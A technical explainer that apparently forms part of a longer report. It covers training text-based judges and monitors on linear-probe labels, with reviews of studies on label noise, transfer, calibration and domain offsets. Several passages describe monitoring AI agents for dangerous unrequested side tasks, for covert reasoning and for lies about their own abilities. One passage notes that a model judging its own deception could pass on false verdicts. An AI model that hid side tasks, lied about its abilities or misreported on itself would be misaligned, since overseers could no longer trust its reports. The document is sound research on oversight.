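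$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\big[\,q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

If the probe gives a text a probability of 0.7, a developer can round this up to a hard label of 1 or keep 0.7 as a soft label.

| Student's probability | Loss with hard label 1 | Loss with soft label 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

The loss on a hard label of $y = 1$ keeps falling as the student's probability $p$ approaches 1, while the loss on a soft label of $q = 0.7$ is lowest when $p$ is also 0.7. The slope of the loss with respect to the student's raw score is $p - y$ for the hard label and $p - q$ for the soft one. When $p$ is 0.9, these slopes are −0.1 and 0.2, so training on the hard label raises the score and training on the soft label lowers it.

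Some developers minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the label. For a label of 0.7, the entropy is 0.61. The cross-entropy is also 0.61 when the student's probability is 0.7, so the divergence is zero. The student can't change the entropy of its labels, so both losses train it in the same way. If the training software accepts only text as a target, the developer can write "1" as the answer with probability 0.7 and "0" otherwise. The average loss is the same, but individual training steps are noisier.

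Soft labels can teach a student which texts are ambiguous. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) used 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli fine-tuned one set of models on the majority verdict (hard labels) and another on the full split of votes (soft labels). The correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.487 with hard labels and 0.643 with soft labels, while accuracy hardly changed (0.769 and 0.778).

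Kohli also tried label smoothing, which makes every hard label less certain by the same amount. At five strengths, the correlation stayed between 0.446 and 0.489, because smoothing adds no information about which items are ambiguous. A probe's soft labels vary from text to text, as the votes did, but a score near 0.5 may mean only that the text is unlike the seed examples, not that people would disagree about it. Soft labels are therefore worth using when hand-checking shows that the texts with middling scores are hard to decide.

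Developers often train a student of several billion parameters with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, and training changes only these thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 32 (the width of the thin matrices), the correction has about 262,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

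### Training on one output token

Martin and Roger's study, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tests single-token training in detail. None of its labels came from a probe, so it bears on how a student learns from labels and not on whether probe labels are good enough to learn from. The study used five datasets:

| Dataset | Size | What counts as positive | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber harm | 50,000 | The user wants help causing cyber harm | Training |
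| Chemical harm | 50,000 | The user wants help causing chemical harm | Training |
| IMDB | 25,000 | A film review is favourable | Training, as an unrelated task |
| ControlArena | 4,000 | An AI agent does something dangerous that nobody requested | Two environments for training, two for testing |
| Covert Reasoning | 1,500 | A model secretly works on a maths problem while answering a biology question | Testing |

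Language models wrote the cyber and chemical conversations from rules about what to block and allow. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each of the 53,333 cyber conversations, and filtering left 46,623. The models writing the conversations were instructed to avoid grey areas, so the data resemble a corpus from which a developer has kept only the conversations with the highest and lowest probe scores, except that the cyber labels are probably more accurate.

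The students were Qwen3 models with 8 billion, 32 billion and 235 billion parameters. Martin and Roger trained them with LoRA at rank 32 and computed the loss only on the final "1" or "0". The students processed the whole transcript but were not trained to reproduce any of it.

The main test was whether a student trained on one task would improve on another. A student trained only on cyber harm gained 75% as much on unseen ControlArena environments as a student trained on ControlArena. For example, if training on ControlArena raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.90, training on cyber harm would raise it to 0.85. Martin and Roger used ControlArena's test set to choose the learning rate that worked best for training on ControlArena. This somewhat inflates the scores of students trained on ControlArena, so the 75% figure may be an underestimate.

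Cyber harm was the unrelated training set closest to the agent transcripts, and it transferred best. On Covert Reasoning, though, the student trained on film reviews did surprisingly well. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the untrained model's very poor calibration on that dataset. Some of the benefit of training on another task may therefore come from learning to use the answer format rather than from learning about harm.

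Data from a neighbouring task also helped when the developer already had some data from the target task. Martin and Roger combined the ControlArena training set with increasing amounts of cyber data, and performance on both ControlArena and Covert Reasoning was still improving when cyber examples outnumbered the others by 14 to 1. Performance stayed the same when they paraphrased the question or asked for "yes" or "no" instead of "1" or "0".

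Transfer can be much weaker than this. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used almost the same training method to teach Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies. They trained on half of the types of lie in their data. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than prompting. Adding more types to the training data didn't help.

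Detectors transferred better between similar kinds of lies. A detector trained on false denials of the ability to handle ASCII text worked well on models that pretended to be bad at chess, since both involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Label quality may have contributed to the poor transfer, because about a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them, and Hopkins and colleagues found even their best labels hard to trust. Together with Martin and Roger's results, these transfer results suggest that the training corpus should resemble the texts the student will judge. A developer can build such a corpus by using the probe to label texts from the target setting, provided that the probe works there.

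### Reasoning after single-token training

Qwen3 models can either answer immediately or reason first. Training Qwen3-8B only on single-token answers about cyber harm, with no examples of reasoning, raised its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94 when it reasoned first.

Martin and Roger read the written reasoning to find out why. Over eight attempts at each transcript, the untrained model mentioned an agent's side task only some of the time, while the trained model mentioned it nearly every time. The trained model also gave higher suspicion scores to the side tasks it mentioned. Scores for innocent transcripts rose slightly but stayed well below the cut-off of 50.

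Martin and Roger also trained the 8B model with reinforcement learning. The model reasoned and gave a score from 0 to 100, and the training rewarded scores on the correct side of 50. Single-token training alone did about as well as reinforcement learning alone, and single-token training followed by reinforcement learning did best. They warn that they had not tuned the reinforcement learning carefully. Early tests on GPT-OSS-20B, a model that always reasons, showed only small and inconsistent gains with reasoning.

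Training also improved the model's summaries. Some monitoring systems have one model summarise long transcripts before another judges them, but this approach fails if the summary leaves out the dangerous action. After single-token training on ControlArena, a model's summaries mentioned side tasks more often and described them as suspicious more often. After training on cyber harm, the summaries mentioned side tasks no more often than before but described more of them as suspicious.

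These results matter for probe labels because a probe can supply the "1" or "0" but not an explanation. A developer could train the student on that single token, then turn on reasoning for difficult cases. It is uncertain whether the gain would persist with the errors in probe labels, since Martin and Roger trained on labels they treated as correct.

### Overflowing and sticking

Martin and Roger name two ways a student can fail to follow its prompt. It overflows when it flags more than the prompt asks for. They trained a model to answer whether a conversation involved a cyberattack, and it also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation. A student sticks when it continues to apply the trained rule after the question changes. When they showed the model conversations about cyber harm and asked whether the user was French, it tended to answer "yes" to the harmful ones, though it had answered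 the question correctly before training.

Both failures occur because the student learns its task from the training data instead of the prompt. If every example has the same question, a student that ignores the question can get the same loss as one that uses it. Overflowing is possible because a training set of only cyberattacks and harmless requests doesn't distinguish "cyber harm" from "harm of any kind". Sticking appeared when the new texts closely resembled the training data. The agent transcripts were different enough from the cyber conversations for the student to follow the new prompt.

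A student trained on the labels of a single probe is at risk of both problems, because the probe measures one property and the developer will probably use the same question throughout. Overflowing could be especially hard to notice. If the probe gives high scores to related kinds of harm, the student will learn from its labels to flag them too, and a better prompt may not correct this.

Martin and Roger largely fixed both failures by training the student on general instructions afterwards, which made it only slightly worse at the original task. Each example in this second stage has a different request, and the right response depends on it, so ignoring the prompt increases the loss. GPT models had written the answers in the instruction dataset, so Martin and Roger replaced them with answers from the Qwen3 model to avoid also teaching the student another model's style. A student with only a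 classification head can't go through this stage, because it no longer produces text.

Mixing the classification and instruction examples in one shuffled set worked much less well. Training software usually averages the loss over all the tokens that count towards it. A classification example contributes one such token, while an instruction example contributed about 4,000 on average. Martin and Roger had 3,000 classification examples and 200,000 instruction examples, so a shuffled batch of 64 would contain about one classification example, whose answer would account for roughly one part in 250,000 of the loss. Training would therefore do almost nothing to improve the student's classifications.

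One solution is to do all the classification training first. Every token that counts toward the loss in those batches is a verdict, and the student retains most of what it learned through the instruction training that follows. This did about as well as classification training alone at all three model sizes. Martin and Roger report that the effect lasted much better in the 235B model than in the 8B one, but they varied the amount of instruction data only on the 8B model, because repeated runs on the larger one would have cost too much. The other solution is to shuffle the data but multiply the loss on classification examples by a constant. This was also effective in their test, which used a constant of 125.

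### The model's own verdicts as labels

Martin and Roger also trained a student without any correct labels. Because the model judged better when it reasoned, they had it reason about every text in the dataset and used its verdicts as labels for single-token training. They then had the improved model label the texts again and repeated the process five times. Performance rose with each round and approached that of a model trained on the correct labels.

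In this loop, as in probe labelling, the developer starts with unlabelled texts, gets labels from a model and trains a student to produce the same labels directly. In both cases, the training set includes the labeller's mistakes, and the student may learn them.

The loop takes its labels from what the model writes, while a probe derives them from the model's activations. The loop needs no seed labels, but it has no outside source to correct a misunderstanding of the property, so a model that consistently misreads the question could become more confident in the wrong answer. Seed labels give a probe at least some of this correction. The loop's labeller also improves from round to round, whereas a probe stays the same unless the developer refits it.

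The loop is probably the simpler choice when a model can describe the property well in writing and has no reason to misreport it. It is less suitable for a property such as the model's own deception, because any false verdicts the model gave would become training data for its successor.

### How long a fine-tuned judge stays accurate

A judge learns from existing texts, but later models may write differently. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. Their judges saw one correct and one incorrect reply to the same question and had to choose the correct one. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. The replies came from older, weaker models, including Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, and newer, stronger ones, including Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B.

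These judges gave an explanation before the verdict. Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o write explanations and verdicts, then checked the verdicts against the known answers. They trained three models in three ways: by imitating the correct outputs, by learning to prefer correct outputs to incorrect ones (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and by combining the two. A judge scored a point only if it chose the correct reply both when that reply came first and when it came second, so random guessing would score about 25%.

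On the mathematics problems, all nine judges trained on older models' replies did worse on newer models' replies, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The age of the training data doesn't explain all of this decline. The three models used to make these judges lost 2.7 to 4.7 points even before fine-tuning, so the newer replies were probably harder to judge. A better measure of the effect of age is the gain in accuracy on newer replies from training on newer models' replies instead, which was 0.3 to 7.6 points. The largest gain was for Ministral-8B trained with both methods, whose accuracy rose from 53.3% to 60.9%.

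The retrained judges remained usable on older replies, scoring between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on those replies. Developers may also be able to update an existing judge instead of starting again each time. Singh and colleagues trained judges on older replies with DPO, then gave them one more pass of training on newer ones. Two of the three came within a point of a judge trained from scratch on the newer replies, while the third, based on Llama-3.1-8B, remained more than 3 points behind.

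Unfamiliar questions caused larger drops in accuracy. Singh and colleagues tested judges on new replies to questions from the training set and on questions the judges had never seen. On the mathematics problems, accuracy was lower for unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons. The biggest judge, Mistral-24B, had the largest drop, from 81.3% to 71.1%. The drops on MMLU-Pro were smaller, at most 4.5 points. A developer who tests a student on new replies to old prompts could therefore overestimate how well it will do in use, so the hand-checked test set should contain prompts absent from the training data.

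The exact figures may not apply to a student that flags single texts, because choosing between two solutions to a mathematics problem is a different task. If newer texts do reduce the student's accuracy, the developer can easily update it by running the original subject model over a sample of them, labeling them with the existing probe and continuing the student's training. The probe may also be less accurate on these texts, so people need to check some of the new labels before the training continues. If the developer wants to read the activations of a newer subject model instead, the old probe's weights won't work on them, so the seed examples have to go through the new model to train another probe.

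## What a student that reads only text can recover

Suppose a model gives the same reply in two conversations, first under instructions to be honest and then under instructions to deceive. The probe scores the reply 0.1 in the first conversation and 0.9 in the second. If the student's training data contain the reply but not the instructions, the student gets the same text with two different labels. It then minimizes its loss by answering 0.5, the average.

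This holds for any text. Let $x$ be whatever the student reads and $s$ the probe's soft label. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the expected loss of a student that answers $p$ is the soft-label loss given earlier, with the average label for that text, $m = \mathbb{E}[s \mid x]$, in place of $q$. It is lowest at $p = m$. Squared error leads to the same answer, because

$$\mathbb{E}[(s-p)^2 \mid x] = \text{Var}(s \mid x) + (m-p)^2$$

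and the student controls only the last term. With enough data and capacity, the student therefore approaches $\mathbb{E}[s \mid x]$, the average probe score given the text. Real corpora rarely contain the same text twice, so in practice the student estimates this average from texts that resemble one another, and its pretraining largely determines which texts those are.

### Missing data and missing computation

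The two conversations above contradict each other only because the student can't see the instructions, and the contradiction disappears if it reads every token the subject model read. With fixed weights, a model's activations depend only on its input tokens, so a second run over the same tokens gives the same activations apart from small rounding differences. Sampling a reply involves chance, but the sampled tokens then become part of the text. Each full text therefore has one probe score, and $\mathbb{E}[s \mid x]$ is that score.

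A student with the full text has the same input as the subject model, but it can't reproduce the subject model's computation, which depends on weights that the student doesn't have and can't work out from the text. However, the student is itself a language model trained on much the same kind of text, so it may already compute something close to what the probe measures, or it may find a simpler way to predict the same score.

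If data are missing, a larger student won't help, and the developer has to restore the text. If the computation is missing, a larger student, more labels or a student more closely related to the subject model might help.

The text a student reads may be incomplete because logs omit the system prompt, a provider hides the model's reasoning, or a developer cuts long transcripts or drops retrieved documents. How much the student loses depends on which part of the text held the evidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast real events from news articles in the prompt. They removed articles one at a time and checked whether the forecast and the written reasoning changed. In 23% of the cases where removing an article had a large effect, the forecast changed but the reasoning did not. A student that read only the reasoning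 would miss these changes, although a student with the whole prompt could at least detect that the article was gone.

Hiding the subject model's reasoning from the student may sometimes matter little. When Sarfati and colleagues forced a model to answer before it had reasoned, a single pass usually recovered the answer and confidence the model would give after reasoning. If the subject model has largely settled on its answer by the end of the prompt, the student may also need only the prompt.

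### Random errors and errors that follow the text

Probe labels contain mistakes, and their effect on the student depends on whether they follow a pattern. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability that a text has the property. Suppose that a positive gets a negative label with probability $a$, and a negative gets a positive label with probability $b$, whatever the text contains. A positive label can then arise from a correctly labelled positive or a wrongly labelled negative, so the student learns

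$$P(\text{label} = 1 \mid x) = (1-a)\,\eta(x) + b\,(1-\eta(x)) = (1-a-b)\,\eta(x) + b$$

This is linear in $\eta(x)$, and it increases with $\eta(x)$ as long as $a + b$ is below 1. The student's scores then span a narrower range than the true probabilities but rank the texts in the same order.

The strict threshold in the earlier example with 10,000 texts missed 40% of positives and wrongly flagged 0.2% of negatives. If those errors were random, $a$ would be 0.4 and $b$ would be 0.002. A text that is certainly positive would get a score of 0.6, and a text with even odds would get 0.301. A developer who kept the student's cut-off at 0.5 would flag only texts with a true probability above 0.83. The remedy is to lower the cut-off or to undo the squeeze with

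$$\eta(x) = \frac{p - b}{1-a-b}$$

Averaged over a corpus, this is the same correction that estimates the share of positives from the share of flagged texts.

Random errors also slow learning. They multiply the difference between positives and negatives by $1-a-b$, so the student needs roughly $1/(1-a-b)^2$ times as many examples to detect it, or about 2.8 times as many for the strict threshold. When $a + b$ equals 1, the labels carry no information, and when it exceeds 1, the ranking reverses.

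However, a probe's errors are not random in this sense, because the same text always gets the same score. The error rates then depend on the text, as $a(x)$ and $b(x)$, and the formula no longer guarantees that the ranking is preserved. The probe that rated a harmless question as high-stakes because it contained the word "emergency" is an example. Suppose such a probe catches every real positive containing the word but also flags 90% of the harmless messages containing it. For messages with the word, the learned probability can range only from 0.9 to 1. More labels from the same probe would reinforce the student's mistake. Errors that vary with the domain of the data have the same effect.

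Whether a probe's mistake behaves like noise depends partly on the student. A mistake caused by some obscure interaction in the subject model may look random to a student that can't detect the cause, and it will tend to average out over similar texts. But the student will copy a mistake that the probe makes whenever a particular word or format appears.

### Students that surpass their labels

The best-known test of whether a student can do better than its labels is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on the results. They also trained the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling, then measured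 how much of the gap the student had closed:

$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{small model}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{small model}}$$

If the small model is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students consistently outperformed the models that had labelled their data. On language tasks, a GPT-4 student trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model nearly matched GPT-3.5. This required an extra loss term that rewarded the student for keeping its own confident predictions when they disagreed with the labels. Predicting which chatbot replies people prefer was much harder, and ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the gap.

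The usual explanation is that the large student models had already learned most of what the task needed during pretraining, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do. The small model's mistakes were also harder to learn than the task. On some datasets the students improved at first and then got worse, because with longer training they learned the mistakes too.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) put this into mathematical form in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They consider a student trained with squared error. If the functions it can learn form a convex set that includes the truth, then

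$$\text{error of student} \;\le\; \text{error of labels} \;-\; \text{disagreement between student and labels}$$

where each term is a mean squared difference. Geometrically, the student is the point in the set closest to the labels, and moving to that point also brings it closer to the truth. If the labels have an error of 0.10 and the student's answers differ from them by 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. A student that copies its labels perfectly gains nothing. The guarantee also lapses if the student can't express the truth, and a finite training set can weaken it.

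Such gains are often less likely with probe labelling. In weak-to-strong training, the student is more capable than the model that supplies its labels. A developer who probes a 70B model and trains an 8B judge reverses this, and the judge may be no better at recognising the property than the probe is. The student is most likely to surpass its labels when a small seed set has made the probe inaccurate and most language models already recognise the property.

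### Teaching a model to state the probe's confidence

Harmfulness depends mostly on what a text says, and the correct options that Brown and Russell's students learned to pick were facts about the world. Whether a particular model is likely to be right also depends on that model's training, so predicting this is a harder test of what text can convey. The most direct experiment on turning a probe's score into written output uses this target.

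Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model answered factual questions with its reasoning, a short answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. The stated confidence was far too high. On SimpleQA, a set of hard questions, Qwen got about 7% right, and its confidence exceeded its accuracy by an average of 66 percentage points.

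Calibration was measured with expected calibration error (ECE). Answers were sorted into ten bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. An ECE of zero means that mean confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

Their method, Probe-SD (for probe-guided self-distillation), has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict whether an answer will be correct. The probe reads the activation at the last token before the answer, after the reasoning has finished. The seed data came from 10,000 questions in the TriviaQA quiz dataset, with another language model marking the answers.
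2. Sample 20 responses to each of 15,000 training questions and let the probe score all 300,000.
3. Replace the confidence stated in each response with the probe's score, both at the end and wherever the reasoning mentions it. In one response, Qwen named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so the 85 became 66, and the wrong answer stayed in the training data.
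4. Have a judge model, Gemma-4-31B, check whether the wording still fits the new number, since "definitely" next to a confidence of 35 would teach the student to contradict itself. For each question, keep the first response that gets full marks for coherence, starting with those whose scores are closest to the question's average.
5. Fine-tune the base checkpoint of the same model family on 10,000 of these responses. A base checkpoint is the model before its makers trained it to follow instructions and reason. For Qwen, the tokens of the final score counted three times as much as the others in the loss.

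The student then answers questions itself and states its own confidence, rather than judging another model's text. The experiment therefore tests whether fine-tuning can teach a model to express a probe's signal in words, not whether a separate judge can recover the subject model's confidence.

The results for Qwen3-14B are below. "Other datasets" is the average over three sets of factual questions that the training did not use.

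| Source of confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Probe on the original model | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.795 |
| Student, labelled with the probe's score for each response | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Student, labelled with the question's average probe score | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| Student, labelled with the share of sampled answers that were correct | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
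| Student, trained on whether each answer was correct | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |

The probe labels account for nearly all the improvement in calibration. A student trained in the same way but with the original confidence figures still had an ECE of 0.522 on the other datasets. Results were similar for Ministral, whose ECE fell from 0.634 to 0.140, or to 0.089 when the labels were question averages.

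The student ranked answers almost as well as the probe, but its calibration on unfamiliar questions was clearly worse. The comparison is not exact, because the probe scored the original model's answers and the student scored its own. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the student was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.058 compared with the probe's 0.089, so these results don't support a general rule that a student must do worse than its probe.

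The student seems to inherit the probe's blind spots. Xi and colleagues asked the models other multiple-choice questions, each with the options in four different orders. The probe still gave an average score of 0.67 on questions where the original model chose the same wrong answer every time. The student gave an average of 0.69 on its own consistently wrong answers.

The student in the last row of the table was trained with the method from *ConfTuner* (2025), which needs no probe. Its loss, a tokenized Brier score, penalises the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and whether its answer was correct. This student ranked unfamiliar answers best. When Xi and colleagues started Probe-SD from the same instruction-tuned Qwen model, the ConfTuner student was also slightly better calibrated on the other datasets (0.125 against 0.135), though not on TriviaQA. These differences are imprecise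 because there was only one ConfTuner run and it adjusted far fewer weights. Probe-SD was clearly more consistent. When the ConfTuner student mentioned a confidence in its reasoning, its final figure differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD.

### Why more accurate labels made a worse student

Surprisingly, one row of the table shows that average probe scores produced a better student than the share of sampled answers that were correct, which directly measures how often a model gets a question right. The probe scores were also the less accurate labels. When Xi and colleagues checked both against held-out samples, with ten samples per question, the typical error was 0.187 for the average probe score and 0.077 for the measured share.

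The two kinds of label rank the training examples differently, and the probe's values are less extreme. Two hybrid students were trained to separate these effects. The first student's labels kept the ranking from measured accuracy but took their values from the probe. Its ECE halved on TriviaQA but did not improve on the other datasets. The second student's labels kept the probe's ranking but took their values from measured accuracy, and its ECE on the other datasets fell from 0.228 to 0.145, most of the way to Probe-SD's 0.113. The ranking was therefore the main source of the gain on unfamiliar questions.

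About 92% of that hybrid's improvement in squared error came from questions that the students almost never answered correctly. On those questions, the average stated confidence was 29% for the student trained on measured accuracy and 18% for the student with the probe's ranking.

Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's labels are easier to learn than measured accuracy. A probe can use only what the model's activations contain, so its labels vary with things the model represents, and a student with similar representations can learn the pattern. Measured accuracy also depends on things that these activations don't capture. A student can memorise their effect on each training question but can't apply it to new ones. Even when the text fully determines both sets of labels, $\mathbb{E}[s \mid x]$ can be much easier to estimate from 10,000 examples for one set than for the other.

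Their evidence is that students reproduced the probe's labels more closely than they reproduced measured accuracy, even on training questions. The correlation between the label and the student's stated confidence was 0.92 for Probe-SD and 0.86 for measured accuracy. They say the result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, and they tested it only on Qwen. If the explanation is right, having fewer errors is not enough reason to choose one labelling method over another, and a small trial with a student on held-out texts would be more informative.

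### Predicting the score before the answer exists

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) separates missing computation from missing data more cleanly, although its student is a linear predictor, not a language model. Kale first trained a linear probe on a model's activations after it had answered, to predict whether the answer was correct. He then used the probe's scores, rather than the confidence the model states in words, as labels to train the student on the same model's activations before the answer. Because the student reads activations, the study does not test how well text can replace them.

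Kale tested five open-weight models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters on factual, logical and mathematical questions. The AUROCs below are averages over the models:

| Questions | Before the answer, trained on correctness | Before the answer, trained on the later probe's scores | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logical | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematical | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

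By these averages, the predictor trained on probe scores recovered between half and three-quarters of the gap. Kale gives different figures, 66%, 59% and 32%, possibly because those are averages of each model's own recovery.

The models always chose their most likely next token, so the question determined both the answer and every activation that the later probe read. In principle, the early predictor therefore had as much information as the later probe. But it lacked the computation the model does while writing its answer, and a linear predictor could make up for only part of that. Recovery in Kale's figures was also lowest on the mathematical questions, which need the most working out.

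Labels from a fallible probe worked better than the correct outcomes on which the probe was trained, probably because the probe's labels contain less chance variation. If a model gets 70% of a certain kind of question right, the correctness labels for those questions are ones and zeros with a variance of 0.21, while a good probe would label them all about 0.7. Both sets of labels have the same average, so they lead to the same ideal student, but the student can learn that average from fewer examples when the labels vary less.

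Kale also reports that a predictor trained on probe scores for 25 examples beat one trained on 25 correctness labels. However, the probe had learned from the whole training set, so the first predictor indirectly depended on more labelled data. The result is still encouraging for a developer who has already trained a good probe.

### A filter that removed the low-confidence labels

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a failure in a study that registered its method and stopping rule before collecting any evaluation data. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times, and the number of correct answers, rather than a probe, determined each question's confidence label, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but that term usually means how often a model's answers agree with one another. Counting correct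 answers requires an answer key, so the labels are closer to the measured accuracy that Xi and colleagues used.

The registered plan kept a question only if the model's most common answer was correct, so that the student wouldn't learn wrong answers. This removed 893 questions, including all 729 that the model never got right. Nearly every remaining label was at or close to 95%. The student learned to say 95% whatever the question, and the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Under the registered rule, this result meant the study should stop.

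In an exploratory run without the filter, the AUROC rose to 0.774. The student's confidence was almost always either 5% or 95%, because 85% of the labels were one of those values. Answers given 5% confidence were right 22% of the time, and those given 95% were right 77% of the time, so the student could separate good answers from bad ones but was badly calibrated. Its accuracy on the questions also fell, from 57% to 50%. The run used one small model and one random seed, and it came after the registered test had failed, so it needs repeating.

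Cacioli trained another student on the same labels in shuffled order. Shuffling removes any connection between text and label, so $\mathbb{E}[s \mid x]$ is the same for every question and the AUROC should be 0.5. The measured value was 0.501. Both students reached about the same training loss because each had memorised its labels, so a low training loss is not evidence that probe labels contain anything a student can use on new texts. A control with shuffled labels is a much better check and requires only one extra training run.

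Filtering probe labels can also remove too many low scores. Probe-SD's judge could have done this, because it rejected responses whose wording didn't match their new score. With Ministral, only about 19% of the responses with probe scores below 0.2 passed the filter. Uncertain responses tended to be long and to mention several conflicting confidence figures. Xi and colleagues partly corrected for the loss by choosing the final 10,000 responses to restore the original mix of difficulty and accuracy. Comparing the distribution of scores before and after filtering would show whether enough low scores survive.

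A second study by Cacioli, *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, does use a linear probe to produce the confidence labels. A probe's continuous scores could provide more intermediate labels for training than the counts did, which might make the student less likely to answer only 5% or 95%.

### Students from another model family

Probe-SD's student started from the base checkpoint of the model that the probe read. The student and that model share most of their training, and Xi and colleagues' explanation assumes that they also share the relevant representations. They did not test a student from a different model family, though developers would often want a judge from a different family. The rest of this section is inference from their other results.

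Some of the probe's signal should be easy for any language model to learn. The probe predicts which questions a model can answer much better than it predicts which of the model's answers to a given question is right. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.948 over all of Qwen's answers but only 0.743 when it compared answers to the same question. Much of what makes a question hard is common to all models, because obscure facts are rare in any model's training data. A student from another model family could learn to give low scores to questions about obscure subjects without any information specific to Qwen.

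Style alone would be of limited use to the student. Xi and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations, the stated confidence and the probability of the answer's tokens. Its AUROC was 0.858 on TriviaQA but fell to 0.697 on the other datasets, slightly below that of the stated confidence alone.

Information specific to the subject model would be harder for the student to learn. Suppose the subject model can answer 70% of questions about minor footballers, and the student can't tell which 70%. The student's best estimate is then 0.7 for every question, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide which answers to trust. A student from the same model family may have learned many of the same facts, so it could do better. If this is right, using a student from another family should damage its ranking of answers more than its calibration,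 at least on questions like those in the training set.

A student with more knowledge than the subject model may recognise that a confident answer is wrong even though the probe's label is high. Training on that label teaches the student to ignore the mistake. This is appropriate if the developer wants to predict the subject model's confidence, but harmful if the developer wants to know whether the answer is true. In the second case, correctness labels would be better wherever an answer key exists.

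One direct test is to train two students on the same probe labels, one from the probed model's family and one from another, and compare them on questions that only one of the two underlying models can answer. If the outside student's scores follow its own ability on those questions, it has learned to estimate how hard a question is for itself, and it agrees with the probe on other questions because they are similarly difficult for both models.

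## How the method depends on the domain of the data

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 support chats and 1,000 code transcripts, with 100 positives in each domain. The probe gives benign chats a score of 0.2 and positive chats 0.5. It gives benign code 0.6 and positive code 0.9. The ranking is perfect within each domain, but no single threshold produces good labels for the whole corpus:

| Threshold | Chats labelled positive | Code labelled positive | Precision | Recall |
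|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 100, all correct | 1,000, of which 100 correct | 18% | 100% |
| 0.55 | 0 | 1,000, of which 100 correct | 10% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 100, all correct | 100% | 50% |
| 0.35 for chats, 0.75 for code | 100, all correct | 100, all correct | 100% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.55, every code transcript gets a positive label and no chat does. Half the positive labels and half the negative labels are then wrong, so the labels carry information about the domain but none about the property, and the student learns to recognise code. Because code is easy to recognise, the student will agree with the probe's labels on nearly every held-out text, which a developer could mistake for success. At 0.75, every positive label is correct, but the student learns that chats are never positive.

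The AUROC over the pooled corpus is 0.75. Positive code scores above benign texts from both domains, while positive chats score above benign chats but below benign code (0.5 versus 0.6).

Soft labels have the same offset. The text makes the domain obvious, so a student trained on soft labels learns to score benign code at 0.6 and a positive chat at 0.5. The domain accounts for 83% of the variance in these labels, so a student could fit most of that variance without learning anything about the property. Changing the temperature or adding the same constant to every raw score doesn't help, because neither changes the order of the scores. But soft labels keep the gap of 0.3 between positives and negatives within each domain, which hard labels made with a threshold of 0.55 lose. If the student also learns this gap, the developer can still set a separate threshold for each domain on the student's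 scores.

Ranked labels avoid the problem if both texts in a pair come from the same domain, because the offset cancels.

### Where the offset comes from

Suppose that code activations differ from chat activations by a fixed vector $d$. The raw score of a code transcript is then

$$w \cdot (h + d) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot d$$

so every code transcript's score shifts by $w \cdot d$, whatever the transcript contains. If all the seed examples are chats, nothing in the fitting keeps $w \cdot d$ small. If the seed set includes both domains with the same share of positives, a large shift increases the loss, and logistic regression will mostly avoid it. But if most of the seed positives happen to be code, logistic regression will treat code as evidence of the property.

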